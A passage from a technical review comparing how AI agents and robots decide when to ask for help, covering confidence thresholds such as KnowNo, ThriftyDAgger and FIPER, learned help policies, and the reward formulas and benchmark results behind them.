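where e is 1 if acting alone would go wrong and 0 otherwise, c_err is the cost of an error and c_ask the cost of a question. Averaged over similar situations, e becomes p, and the loss is lowest if the robot always asks when p > c_ask/c_err and never asks below that. He and colleagues, however, apply this cut-off to P(ask), the output of the trained model, instead of to p. If the training has worked, P(ask) is already close to 0 or 1 and the mistake does little harm. For intermediate values, the costs count twice.

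In the experiments, the versions trained with reinforcement learning and learning to defer both achieved high task accuracy while asking a moderate number of questions. The supervised version's rate of asking varied more across people and homes. A model prompted with two examples also did well on tasks but asked the most questions. He and colleagues present these results mainly as curves and find no consistent winner between reinforcement learning and learning to defer.

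They also combine accuracy and questions in a single score, which is accuracy divided by one plus the number of questions per step. One more question improves this score only if it raises the chance of correct assistance by more than the current score. A robot with a score of 0.6 should therefore ask only when its guess has more than a 60 per cent chance of being wrong, assuming that the answer always corrects it. The training reward with c = 0.2 favours asking once that chance reaches 40 per cent. Because training and testing use different thresholds for asking, small differences in the score are hard to interpret.

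### Crediting a question for its reply

PACT's simulator gives the right answer to any question, so the robot never learns to word its questions well. A reward for the final result does reflect how questions are worded but, as in Ask4Help, gives little indication of which request helped. CIGAsk, a training method from Li and colleagues, scores each question separately.

The method keeps a frozen copy of the model as a scorer. The scorer reads the conversation so far, including the user's reply, and the software records the probability it gives to the correct answer. The software then deletes the reply and records the probability again. The question's score is

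log P(correct answer | conversation) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply).

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. The method multiplies this by 0.3 to get the reward. A reply that only repeats the original question scores about 0. The scorer has to stay frozen, or the standard would change as the model learns. When Li and colleagues used the current model as the scorer instead, the model asked about only 23 per cent of ambiguous queries, compared with 87 per cent with the frozen scorer.

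A score for replies can't correct a model that never asks, so a separate bonus rewards the decision to ask. The training data mark each query as ambiguous or clear. For an ambiguous query, the model receives 0.3 if it asks and −0.3 if it doesn't. For a clear one, it receives −0.3 if it asks and 0 if it doesn't. If a query is ambiguous with probability p, asking earns 0.3(2p − 1) on average and not asking earns −0.3p, so the bonus alone favours asking when p is above one third. Scaling the bonus doesn't change this threshold, which is the same as in PACT with no penalty for asking.

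A later training step can weaken the intended asymmetry. The model makes five attempts at each query, all with the same label, and the software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the spread. If the five answers are equally good, the division turns the gap of 0.6 on ambiguous queries and the gap of 0.3 on clear ones into updates of the same size. This moves the cut-off to one half. The asymmetry remains only to the extent that the answers differ in quality.

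The average reply score within each group is also subtracted from each reply score in that group. A question earns credit for bringing a more useful reply than the other questions about the same query, so the agent mainly learns from these scores how to word its questions. The results on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text, are consistent with this. GPT-4o played the user, with instructions to push back on vague questions. The answer score, from 0 to 1, measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one.

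| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Then reward for the answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answer and reply scores | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer score and ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The bonus produces most of the asking, and the reply scores improve the answers. An untrained model whose prompt let it choose whether to ask did so for about 33 per cent of ambiguous queries and 41 per cent of clear ones, so it asked more often when it had less need to.

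The model in the last row would ask users many unnecessary questions. Only 16 per cent of PACIFIC's queries are ambiguous, so at the rates shown, it would ask about roughly 36 queries in every 100, and 22 of those would already be clear. A different base model, Gemma-2-9B, trained with the same method, asked about 81 per cent of ambiguous queries and only 3 per cent of clear ones. That comes to about 16 queries in 100, fewer than three of them clear. Its answer score was slightly lower, at 0.774, but most users would probably accept that for less than half the interruptions. Every result comes from a single training run, so it isn't certain that the base model caused the difference.

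The scores also depend on how accurately the simulated user answers. When a 7-billion-parameter open model replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user, the answer score was 0.783. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it was 0.677, and the trained model asked about only 46 per cent of ambiguous queries. In a check of eight conversations, the smaller simulator's reply matched the intended meaning once, while the larger one's matched all eight times. In one case, the smaller simulator was asked which expense the user meant and named the wrong one. A good question then earns no reward, so the model learns to ask less often.

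### Planning ahead or judging one step

In several of these methods, the reward comes down to estimating one probability and asking above a cut-off. The clearest case is R2V, in which a small language model does the work and a larger one is the helper. Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues (2026), in *R2V Agent*, run the small model alone and label every step of a failed episode as risky. A small network then learns to predict the label, which amounts to estimating one minus the unaided success probability. If the charge for a step is c_S with the small model and c_L with the large one, and failure costs κ, the agent calls the larger model when the predicted risk exceeds

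(c_L − c_S)/κ.

| Method | Probability it estimates | Asks above |
|---|---|---|
| Trinh and colleagues, step reward | The question hits a gap | 0.25 |
| He and colleagues, reinforcement learning | The robot's guess is wrong | (1 + c)/3 |
| He and colleagues, learning to defer | The robot's guess is wrong | c_ask/c_err |
| Li and colleagues, ambiguity bonus | The query is ambiguous | 1/3, or up to 1/2 after rescaling |
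| Hemadri and colleagues | The small model fails alone | (c_L − c_S)/κ |

R2V's rule, like any threshold on the unaided success probability, would call for help first at the collapsed tunnel in the earlier example, where help achieves nothing. In the published tests, the larger model could usually rescue a failing episode, and the rule worked well. On text-based household tasks, the small models succeeded 64.6 per cent of the time alone and 98.2 per cent with the larger model handling 41.7 per cent of the steps. On computer-terminal tasks, success rose from 81.1 to 93.3 per cent with 33.9 per cent of calls going to the larger model. A hand-written rule had to send 66.0 per cent of calls to the larger model for similar reliability.

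Reinforcement learning can in principle go beyond a one-step cut-off because it also learns from what happens later in the episode. Let D be the value of the robot's future if it asks now, minus the value if it doesn't. PACT's rule then becomes

p > (1 + c − γD)/3.

At c = 0.2, the cut-off would fall from 40 to 20 per cent if an answer improved later decisions enough to make γD = 0.6. If the daily budget is nearly used up, D may be negative, and the robot should save its question for later.

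He and colleagues report that their reinforcement-learned robot often asked many questions early on and fewer later. This is more likely because its guesses improved as it got to know the person than because it planned ahead. Better guesses lower p, so even a one-step rule produces fewer questions over time. The learning-to-defer version showed the same pattern, although its loss contains nothing about the future. The two versions also performed about equally well, so if reinforcement learning did teach the robot to ask early questions for their later benefit, the gain was too small to show.

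CIGAsk has a similar limit. Suppose a query leaves out both the company and the year, and the agent asks about the company first. The reply may barely change the scorer's probability for the correct answer until the year is also known, so the question about the year gets most of the credit. The question about the company still gets some credit from the final-answer reward, which applies to the whole conversation, but the reply scores were meant to improve on that imprecise signal.

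ReHAC's reward comes closest to the full calculation because C includes every later intervention. Min and colleagues' household agent also counts later requests, through its table of recorded transitions. Feng and colleagues compare ReHAC with random assignment, prompting and imitation, but these comparisons don't separate the benefit of looking ahead from the benefit of judging the present step well.

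Testing whether a policy benefits from training on the whole episode rather than only the present step would require tasks in which one early answer makes several later questions unnecessary. HiL-Bench can't provide such tasks, because its rules require that filling one gap not reveal another. Its rewards also don't depend on when the agent asks. A question asked before the agent has written any code earns the same 0.3 as one asked after hours of work on the wrong assumption, although the delay would matter a lot to a person waiting for the result.

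## Fixed confidence thresholds compared with learned policies

Several of the trained agents in the previous section compare one estimated probability with a cut-off. A fixed confidence threshold does this without training a help policy, so it takes little work to set up and is easy to interpret. The usual problem is choosing the cut-off. If a language model often assigns 80 per cent confidence to wrong plans, a cut-off of 0.7 lets those plans through, and nobody knows how many there are. Roboticists have since found ways to set the cut-off from data, and a learned policy should outperform a threshold set this way to justify its training.

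### A cut-off with a guarantee

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a method for robots that get their plans from a language model. In the paper's example, a person says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter, and the robot should ask which one.

The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives to each letter becomes that option's score. Scoring the written steps directly would work badly, because the probability of a sentence depends heavily on its length.

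The cut-off comes from N earlier situations in which a person has marked the correct option. Let f(x)_y be the score of option y in situation x. For each of these situations, the software computes

κ_i = 1 − f(x_i)_{y_i},

where y_i is the correct option, so κ_i is large when the model gave the right answer a low score. It sorts the N values from smallest to largest and takes the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where ε is the failure rate the user will accept. Call this value q̂. In a new situation, an option survives if

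f(x)_y ≥ 1 − q̂.

If exactly one option passes the cut-off, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose. The method used to set the cut-off is called conformal prediction.

With 19 earlier situations and ε = 0.1, q̂ is the 18th smallest value. If that value is 0.7, the cut-off is 0.3. A robot then has to ask if its two best options score 0.45 and 0.35, but can go ahead if its best option scores 0.8.

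The guarantee comes from counting. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its own κ is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It falls in one of the first 18 with probability 18/20, or 0.9. In general,

P(the correct option survives) ≥ 1 − ε.

This holds even when the model's scores are poor. In one test, GPT-3.5 was strongly biased towards options D and E. KnowNo still reached its target, but it asked for help 86 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent when it used Google's PaLM-2L.

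The inequality holds on average over the calibration sets that the researchers might have collected, and an unlucky set can produce a cut-off that rejects too many correct options. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate for a lower failure rate than they need, so that the target holds with 99 per cent probability for the set they have. With 400 situations and a target of 15 per cent failures, their formula gives a calibration rate of about 11 per cent.

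A task with several steps needs a further change, because the robot's choices affect which situations it meets later. Calibration treats each whole task as one example and gives it the lowest score that a correct option received at any step. That score meets the cut-off exactly when the correct option's score does at every step, so the robot can apply the same cut-off at each step and the guarantee covers the entire task. The lowest score tends to be lower in longer tasks, which lowers the cut-off and leads to more requests for help.

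### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee on task success assumes that new situations resemble the calibration set, that the person always answers correctly, that the model's text input describes the scene accurately, and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. The last assumption failed in trials with a mobile robot in an office kitchen. The plan was right 87 per cent of the time, above the 85 per cent target, but the robot completed only 76 per cent of the tasks.

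KnowNo also limits failures without limiting requests, so a robot that asked at every step would still satisfy the guarantee. A help budget caps the number of requests but allows any number of failures. Ren and colleagues prove that KnowNo keeps the average number of surviving options as small as possible if the model's scores are true probabilities. But choosing between two options interrupts a person as much as choosing among four, and Ren and colleagues leave minimizing the number of requests to future work.

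In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75 per cent. Over 50 trials, it completed 74 per cent of the tasks. It needed help at 58 per cent of steps and asked at least once in 92 per cent of trials. An alternative rule used the same scores without calibration, adding options in order until their total probability passed a set level. With this rule, the robot completed 72 per cent of the tasks and needed help at 72 per cent of steps. Without help, it completed 38 per cent. Calibration reduced requests by about a fifth compared with the alternative rule. Ren and colleagues did not compare KnowNo with a trained help policy.

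### Tuning the cut-off to a rate of requests

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the user choose α, the share of time steps at which the robot should call for help, according to the person's availability. The robot then computes two scores in each state. *Novelty* measures how much the next action varies across several copies of the task policy trained on different samples of the data. *Risk* is one minus an estimate of the discounted probability that the robot reaches its goal alone, which is roughly the probability that it fails without help.

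The software sets separate cut-offs for novelty and risk, each at the (1 − α) quantile of that score across all the states the robot has visited. At α = 0.01, only the top 1 per cent of past states would have exceeded each cut-off. The robot asks for help if either score exceeds its cut-off, so the total rate of requests can approach twice the chosen rate. In one experiment with α = 0.01, novelty triggered requests at 1.15 per cent of steps and risk at 0.79 per cent, together nearly double the target.

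In that experiment, a simulated robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder, and a human supervisor could take control through a keyboard. The help was mainly for training, and the robot afterwards succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts. When the supervisor, rather than the robot, had decided during training when to step in, it succeeded in 57. With help still available after training, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 20 attempts, averaging 1.35 requests and 21 human actions per attempt.

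Ten people then looked after three of these simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session and made 7.9 requests, compared with 3.0 tasks and 22.1 requests with an earlier method, SafeDAgger. SafeDAgger also asks by threshold, but its score predicts whether the robot's action would differ from the supervisor's. A small difference may ruin the grasp, even though a large one may not matter while the gripper moves through empty space. ThriftyDAgger's better score and cut-off tripled the number of completed tasks without a learned help policy.

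### Limiting false alarms

Agents sometimes ask for help when they would have succeeded without it. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a method that limits these requests. FIPER scores how unfamiliar the robot's recent camera images are and how widely its possible next actions are scattered. It raises an alarm only when each score, summed over a short window, exceeds its own cut-off.

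The calibration needs no examples of failure. In the simplest version, the software records each score's highest value in each of several successful runs and sets the cut-off at the (1 − δ) quantile of those values. A new successful run of the same kind then has a probability of at most δ of triggering any false alarm. This limit applies to the whole run, so false alarms do not accumulate over longer tasks. The calibration does not limit how many failures the robot misses.

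FIPER's best overall results, however, came from a cut-off that varies over time, which the proof does not cover. It caught 91 per cent of failures but raised an alarm in 35 per cent of successful runs. The constant cut-off, which the proof covers, caught only 59 per cent of failures and raised an alarm in 13 per cent of successful runs. Römer and colleagues averaged these results over false-alarm limits of 1 to 10 per cent, so even 13 per cent is above all of the limits. This is probably because they changed the scenes in many test runs, for example by resizing the blocks that the robot had to move, and the proof does not cover changed scenes. Nobody responded to the alarms in these experiments, so the results measure how well FIPER predicts failures, not the benefit of help.

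### One score, two uses

Min and colleagues ran the most direct test of a fixed confidence threshold against a learned policy for step-by-step help, using a household agent that has to find objects and bring them to a person. In the easier tasks, the agent picks up an object and puts it somewhere. In the harder ones, the hints are ambiguous and someone may have moved the object.

Min and colleagues trained a language model to estimate p(s), the probability that an agent in state s would go on to succeed alone. They first used this estimate to decide when the agent should give up. They predicted failure if 1 − p(s) rose above a cut-off at any point before the last step. This prediction was correct for 83 to 90 per cent of tasks, depending on the agent and the type of task.

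The 90 per cent accuracy was for GPT-4o-mini on the harder tasks, where the agent succeeded only 23 per cent of the time, so always predicting failure would have been 77 per cent accurate. The test also used the score's highest value over almost the entire run, whereas an agent that is going to give up should do so early. Still, the score clearly helps predict which tasks will fail.

The second use was to request help one step at a time. Min and colleagues set cut-offs that selected the hardest 10 or 30 per cent of states on a separate set of tasks. Whenever p(s) fell below the cut-off, a simulated helper chose the next action, then the agent resumed control. This worked badly. In the run that Min and colleagues illustrate, each piece of help raised p(s) just enough for the agent to take over again. Soon p(s) fell, the agent asked again, and it stayed stuck in states with a low chance of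 success. A run with help at random steps finished the same task at step 10.

### Why the agent keeps asking

A more accurate score would not prevent this. Suppose p(s) is exact, the cut-off is 0.4 and one helped step raises p(s) to 0.5. When the agent acts alone, its present chance of success is the average of its chances one step later, so an exact score moves up and down but has no tendency to rise. The run goes on until either the agent succeeds, when the score is 1, or the score drops back to about 0.4. If x is the probability of dropping back,

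0.4x + 1(1 − x) = 0.5,

which gives x = 5/6. Five times out of six, the agent needs help again. If the score can fall abruptly to well below 0.4, x is smaller, but it is never less than one half.

Suppose instead that the helper keeps control until the score reaches 0.8. The same equation, with 0.8 on the right, gives x = 1/3. Separate cut-offs for asking and resuming therefore remove much of the repetition.

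*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) applied this remedy to robots before Min and colleagues' experiments. The robot calls a supervisor when it predicts that its action would differ too much from theirs, and resumes only when its proposed action is much closer to the supervisor's actual action. On a task of smoothing, aligning and folding a cloth, with a human supervisor, a real robot succeeded in 8 of 10 trials with LazyDAgger and 2 of 10 with SafeDAgger, which uses a single cut-off for both decisions. Five of SafeDAgger's failures were runs that reached the limit of 15 actions.

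Over the ten trials, control passed between robot and supervisor 21 times with LazyDAgger and 53 times with SafeDAgger, but the supervisor made 43 moves with LazyDAgger and 34 with SafeDAgger. If each change of control takes as long as L moves, the supervisor's total time is 21L + 43 with LazyDAgger and 53L + 34 with SafeDAgger. LazyDAgger saves time whenever a change of control takes longer than about 0.28 moves. ThriftyDAgger also has a stricter test for returning control to the robot, which requires the risk score to fall below the median of past states.

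Min and colleagues found evidence against a rule that uses the same confidence cut-off to determine when to ask for help and when to stop receiving it. They did not test a rule with a separate cut-off for each decision.

### From random help to a learned policy

Their own remedy takes into account where help leads. It has four stages.

1. The software runs the agent 21 times on each training task, three times at each of seven probabilities of help from 0 to 1, and calls the simulated helper at random. Counting which state follows which, with and without help, gives estimates of P_ask and P_alone.
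2. For a chosen price r, it starts by setting the expected number of requests M(s) to zero in every state. It then works out M_ask and M_alone as in the Bellman analysis, while learned scores supply the chance of success with and without help. The state gets the label "ask" if the gain in success, divided by the change in requests, is greater than r. The software repeats the calculation until M stops changing.
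3. It repeats this at other prices until M at the starting state fits the help budget, which takes minutes and needs no new runs.
4. A language model learns by imitation to reproduce the labels for all recorded states. This model is the help policy, and it can make decisions in states that are not in the table.

Working backwards through a table like this is dynamic programming, as in the A-B-C example. It accounts for repeated requests because the value of asking at the current step includes the requests likely to follow.

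The second stage contains the slip mentioned earlier, in which the published formula multiplies each request count by a probability of success. If the software follows that formula, it favours asking in states where success is unlikely, much as a threshold on p(s) does. For example, one request might raise the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.3 in one state and from 0.8 to 0.9 in another, with no further requests in either. Both requests are worth making only if r is below 0.1, but the formula sets the limit at 0.1/0.3 = 0.33 for the first state and 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 for the second. Searching for the right r can correct the total number of requests but not the preference for asking where success is unlikely.

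The fourth stage depends on learning from every recorded state. One variant trained the help policy only on states along the route the calculation planned. The two versions were compared at the lowest penalty per request, on training tasks where that route reached a state missing from the table. The variant made 5.9 requests and succeeded 37 per cent of the time, while the full version made 1.8 requests and succeeded 52 per cent of the time.

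### Results on household tasks

In the main test, the agent was a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and the helper was a better-trained model of the same size. Each request gave the agent one step of help.

| When the agent asks | Harder tasks: success | Requests | Easier tasks: success | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30.0% | 0 | 35.0% | 0 |
| At every step | 67.5% | 7.8 | 60.0% | 4.6 |
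| At random, 10% of steps | 47.5% | 1.1 | 37.5% | 0.6 |
| At random, 30% of steps | 50.0% | 2.9 | 50.0% | 1.5 |
| Below a threshold, set for 10% | 42.5% | 1.0 | 32.5% | 0.6 |
| Below a threshold, set for 30% | 42.5% | 1.8 | 57.5% | 3.2 |
| Learned policy, high price | 47.5% | 0.4 | 47.5% | 1.2 |
| Learned policy, middle price | 62.5% | 1.0 | 60.0% | 1.6 |
| Learned policy, low price | 60.0% | 2.2 | 64.9% | 2.9 |

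On the harder tasks, the learned policy at the middle penalty for asking came within five percentage points of the success rate with constant help, using about an eighth of the requests. The fixed threshold used the same number of requests, but its success rate was 20 points lower.

There were only 40 test tasks of each type, so the 20-point difference is 25 successes compared with 17. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, the standard error of that difference is about 11 points. The learned policy is probably better, but how much better is very uncertain. The threshold succeeded on just two fewer tasks than random asking did with a similar number of requests.

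An appendix gives more support for the claim that the threshold chooses badly when to ask. It compares the threshold with random asking on the harder tasks, using two agents, two helpers and two levels of asking. Agents using the threshold succeeded less often in seven of the eight comparisons, although they often made fewer requests as well. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with help from a tree search, which succeeded 50 per cent of the time with 2.5 requests when using the threshold, compared with 32.5 per cent and 3.9 requests when asking at random.

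Repeated asking cannot be the whole explanation, because the average was one request per task, so only some runs can have involved several. Min and colleagues do not report how many did. A threshold can also fail because it triggers requests where help makes no difference, as at the collapsed tunnel. Their learned policy avoids both problems, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of planning ahead from the benefit of knowing where help works. A rule that asked whenever the estimated gain from help exceeded a fixed number would have separated them, and the scores for it were already available.

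The learned policy's advantage also depended on the helper. When tree search helped the LLaMA agent, the learned policy succeeded on 45 per cent of tasks and random asking on 43 per cent, a difference of one task, with both using 1.4 requests.

Min and colleagues attribute a drop in success under the high penalty for asking to frequent help, which they say takes the agent into unfamiliar states where it produces invalid actions. But their tables show the fewest requests under the high penalty, 0.4 per task. They may have reversed the labels in the text, because they also describe success on the training tasks as greatest under the high penalty, while the table shows it greatest under the low one. If so, their explanation concerns the fall from 62.5 to 60.0 per cent, a difference of one task. This result is weak evidence that frequent help confuses an agent trained only on its own runs, though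 it may well do so.

### Choosing between them

A threshold suits a decision the agent makes once. If a helper who takes over for the rest of the task always succeeds with the same probability h, the agent should ask when its unaided success probability is below h − r. If the helper is good at some tasks and poor at others, no single threshold is right. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a review of 50 works, reports similarly that in research on systems that pass difficult inputs from one model to another, plain confidence thresholds are enough only under restrictive conditions.

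A learned policy has a greater potential advantage over a fixed threshold when help comes one step at a time and each request changes the need for the next. Even then, the first improvement to try is a second threshold for returning control, which needs little extra data. In the navigation experiments, the learned policy of Singh and colleagues beat a threshold at every level of help, but the one in Just Ask had no general advantage.

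KnowNo's approach is the obvious choice among these methods for someone who has to guarantee a failure rate in advance. None of the learned policies here guarantees one, and Min and colleagues' predicted usage is only an estimate. The reliability of KnowNo's guarantee depends on how well the calibration set matches the place where the robot works. A user who cares more about avoiding needless interruptions could use FIPER's limit on false alarms and accept that the robot may miss many failures.

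Thresholds are also easier to inspect. After a bad decision by KnowNo, an engineer can check the five scores against the cut-off to see which options passed. Min and colleagues' table can be checked in a similar way because it records the estimated gain and expected requests for each state. But the language model that makes the decisions at test time outputs only a number, and a new state has no table entry to compare it with.

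The methods need very different amounts of data. Labelling KnowNo's 400 calibration examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. FIPER used 50 successful runs in each simulation and 10 for each real task. Min and colleagues' random runs called the helper at about half of all steps. Over 1,000 training tasks, that would require roughly 90,000 helped steps if the runs were as long as the test runs on the harder tasks. A model can supply this help easily, but a person who spent ten seconds on each step would need 250 hours. A learned policy of this kind is therefore realistic mainly when the helper is a program, or when a program can stand in for the person during training.

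A threshold can be adjusted as soon as the help budget changes. Hoque and colleagues, for example, suggest lowering ThriftyDAgger's α at night, when fewer operators are available. Min and colleagues can reuse their recorded runs to find a new penalty for asking for help within minutes, but this changes the training labels, so the language model must be retrained. Singh and colleagues avoid this retraining by training a single policy for many failure penalties.

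## Asking in unfamiliar environments with no helper during training

Min and colleagues' help policy could make decisions in states missing from its table, but only after training on records of many thousands of helped steps. Learning when to ask is harder if the agent has no helper until it enters a new environment. Suppose a robot has learned to reach every goal in its training buildings. Help can't raise its chance of success in any state there, so reinforcement learning with any penalty for asking teaches it never to ask. When it gets lost in a new building, it will therefore keep going without asking for help.

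An agent trained without a helper needs some other way to tell when help would be useful. Researchers have tried the spread of the agent's possible outcomes, disagreement among several trained models, the task policy's confidence, and the distance from familiar situations. These signals all describe the agent's own situation and don't measure what a helper could add.

### Asking where outcomes vary most

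*Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Singi, He and colleagues, 2023) presents HULA, a method that trains an agent without a helper and has it estimate the variance of its return (the total discounted reward from the current state onwards). After training, the agent asks for help whenever the estimate reaches a cut-off.

The variance is the average squared return minus the square of the average return. The agent already estimates the average return as a Q-value. Write G for the return, R for the immediate reward and G′ for the return from the next step on. Then G = R + γG′, and squaring both sides gives

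G² = R² + 2γRG′ + γ²G′².

Let U(s, a) be the average squared return after action a in state s. Each step of experience supplies a fresh estimate of it,

U_new = R² + 2γR Q(s′, a′) + γ² U(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state s′. The agent moves U(s, a) a little towards U_new, as it does with Q, and the variance is U(s, a) − Q(s, a)².

The published formula leaves out the factor R in the middle term. Suppose a move gives a reward of −1 and leads to a state where the agent earns 10 or 0 with equal probability, at γ = 1. In that state Q is 5, U is 50 and the variance is 25. The fixed reward adds no uncertainty, so the variance before the move should also be 25. With the recursion above, U is 1 − 10 + 50 = 41 and Q is 4, so the variance is 41 − 16 = 25. With the published formula, it is 45. The omission may be only a misprint, because most of the variance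 maps in the paper look much like those that Singi and colleagues obtained by running the agent many times.

If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the outcome from a state with unaided success probability p has variance p(1 − p). In the earlier tunnel example, the variance is about 0.25 at the fork, 0.16 in the collapsed tunnel and 0.09 in the passable one. With a variance cut-off of 0.2, the robot asks only at the fork, which was the best policy in that example. No threshold on p could produce this policy.

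This success depends on no helper being able to get the robot through the collapsed tunnel. The variance is zero when the robot is sure to succeed alone, but also when it is sure to fail alone. Singi and colleagues argue that help can change little where the variance is low. That is true in the first case, but in the second, help could turn failure into success. If the robot's chance of getting through the collapsed tunnel alone were 0.05 and a helper knew a way through, the variance there would be 0.0475, and the robot would ask in the passable tunnel first.

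The tests used three small grid maps and a program as the helper. On two of the maps the floor was slippery, so a move went the intended way with probability 0.45 and in a random direction otherwise. The helper's moves never slipped. On the third map the agent saw only the 5 × 5 cells around it, and different places could look the same, while the helper saw the whole map.

Singi and colleagues compared HULA with agents that could ask for help during training, with a penalty for each request. Each of these agents made about 70,000 requests while training on a slippery map. On the map with traps, the two methods did about equally well for the same number of requests. On the partly visible map, HULA did better when it could make more than two and up to eight requests. The other slippery map had a risky shortcut. The comparison agent learned to take it and ask for help on the way, but HULA had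 planned its route as if help didn't exist, so it avoided the shortcut and earned less reward.

Users can change HULA's cut-off for asking after training to suit a new help budget, whereas the comparison agent has to be retrained with a different penalty for asking. However, Singi and colleagues trained and tested on the same maps, so only the helper was new at test time. They also didn't compare HULA with random asking or a confidence threshold.

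### Disagreement among plausible reward functions

The variance in HULA comes largely from chance events the agent met in training, such as slipping. In a new building, the agent doesn't know how the place works, and its variance estimate is itself a guess. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) addresses this lack of knowledge directly.

In one experiment, an agent sees a handwritten digit and picks one of eleven actions. Ten of them name a digit and earn 1 if right and 0 if wrong, while the eleventh always earns 0.25. The researchers call the eleventh action asking for help, although nobody answers and the agent knows the action only by its number. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent is shown pictures of clothing or letters. No digit is right for a picture of clothing, but an agent that relied on a single neural network to predict rewards asked for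 help on fewer than 2 per cent of the clothing images. Such an agent prefers naming a digit to asking if the network wrongly predicts a reward above 0.25 for even one of the ten digits.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 networks on the same digits, each with different starting weights and a different order of images. Every network is then a plausible reward function. The networks agree about digits, and they agree that the eleventh action earns 0.25 whatever the image, but they disagree about boots. The agent improves its policy over 100 rounds. In each round, the software

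1. takes N of the networks,
2. works out what the present policy would earn under each, and
3. adjusts the policy to earn more under the k networks that gave the lowest results.

Suppose one network predicts a reward of 0.9 for labeling a boot "5", and another predicts 0.1. An agent that plans for the average expects 0.5 and answers "5", but one that plans for the lower prediction expects only 0.1 and asks for help instead.

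With k = 1 and N = 20, the agent asked for help with 89 per cent of clothing images and 68 per cent of letters, but only 2 per cent of new digits, so it was not simply asking about everything. The letters it tried to answer, such as o, s and z, resembled digits.

These figures come from planning for each image separately. When the agent made one plan for all the images in a set, it asked for help on at most 29 per cent of clothing images and 6 per cent of letters. When planning for a single image of a boot, the software can pick the network that is most pessimistic about that boot. For 10,000 images, it picks the network with the lowest average, which may still be optimistic about many of them. The same k and N can therefore make the agent very cautious or hardly cautious at all, depending on how the designer groups the situations.

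The agent needed no helper during training, but it did need to learn the reward for asking. With some noise in the rewards and only 1 per cent of the digits for training, planning for the worst networks no longer led to more asking, because the networks hadn't learned that the reward for the eleventh action, asking for help, is constant. With 10 per cent of the digits, planning for the worst networks led to more asking again.

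In another test, a signal in the input showed whether help was available. Asking earned 0.05 if it was and lost about 1.22 if it wasn't, while a blind guess lost 0.1 on average. When shown clothing, the cautious agents asked far more often than the others if help was available. If it wasn't, they never asked and favoured the answers with the smallest penalties for a mistake.

The method assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the state and is uncertain only about rewards. But a robot in an unfamiliar building usually knows that reaching the goal is good and doesn't know where the corridors lead. Mohammedalamen and colleagues also had to evaluate each policy exactly over a table of states, which is practical only for small problems.

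### A benchmark with new tasks and a new helper

*YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of simulated tasks for comparing help policies trained without a helper or a known reward for asking. Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues call this setting YRC-0, from "yield and request control". As in duo-ai, a coordination policy decides at each step whether the novice (the task policy) or the expert (the helper) acts.

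*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same work, uses 19 environments: three grid mazes, eleven video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm that follows written instructions. The novice masters the training tasks, then faces larger mazes, harder levels or blocks in new colours. All the experts are programs. In the mazes and games they are agents trained on the test tasks, and for the robot arm they are hand-written rules.

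Each step the expert takes subtracts αR̄ from the agent's return, where R̄ is the expert's average return per episode on the test tasks divided by its average number of steps. The user sets α between 0 and 1. At α = 1, an agent that always asks has a return of about zero.

Because users differ in how they value help, Danesh and colleagues run each coordination policy at six values of α, from 1/6 to 1, and score it by the area under the curve of average return against α. Suppose the expert alone earns 12 points in 60 steps, so R̄ is 0.2, and the novice alone earns 4. A coordination policy earns 9, with the expert taking 24 of the steps. After subtracting αR̄ for each step the expert takes, always asking earns 12 − 12α, never asking earns 4, and the coordination policy earns 9 − 4.8α.

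These are all straight lines, because the coordination policy doesn't receive the penalty α as an input and behaves the same at every α. The area under each line depends only on its height at the middle of the range, α = 7/12, where the three policies earn 5, 4 and 6.2. Apart from sampling error, ranking policies by area therefore gives the same order as ranking them by reward at this α, and a user who values the expert's time very differently might prefer another policy. A policy like the one in Ask4Help, which takes the user's preference as an input, could ask less as α rises and so do better across the range.

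### Rehearsing with a weakened novice

The designer still has to choose a confidence threshold without access to the test tasks or the expert. Danesh and colleagues address this by simulating the test with substitutes for both.

| In the test | In the rehearsal |
|---|---|
| New tasks | The training tasks |
| The expert | The trained novice |
| The novice | A weakened novice, trained on fewer tasks |

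The trained novice can stand in for the expert because it has mastered the training tasks. To choose a confidence cut-off, the software runs the weakened novice alone for 64 episodes and records its confidence. The candidate cut-offs are the lowest recorded value, the highest, and every tenth percentile in between. The software tries each candidate with the trained novice as helper and keeps the best one for the real test.

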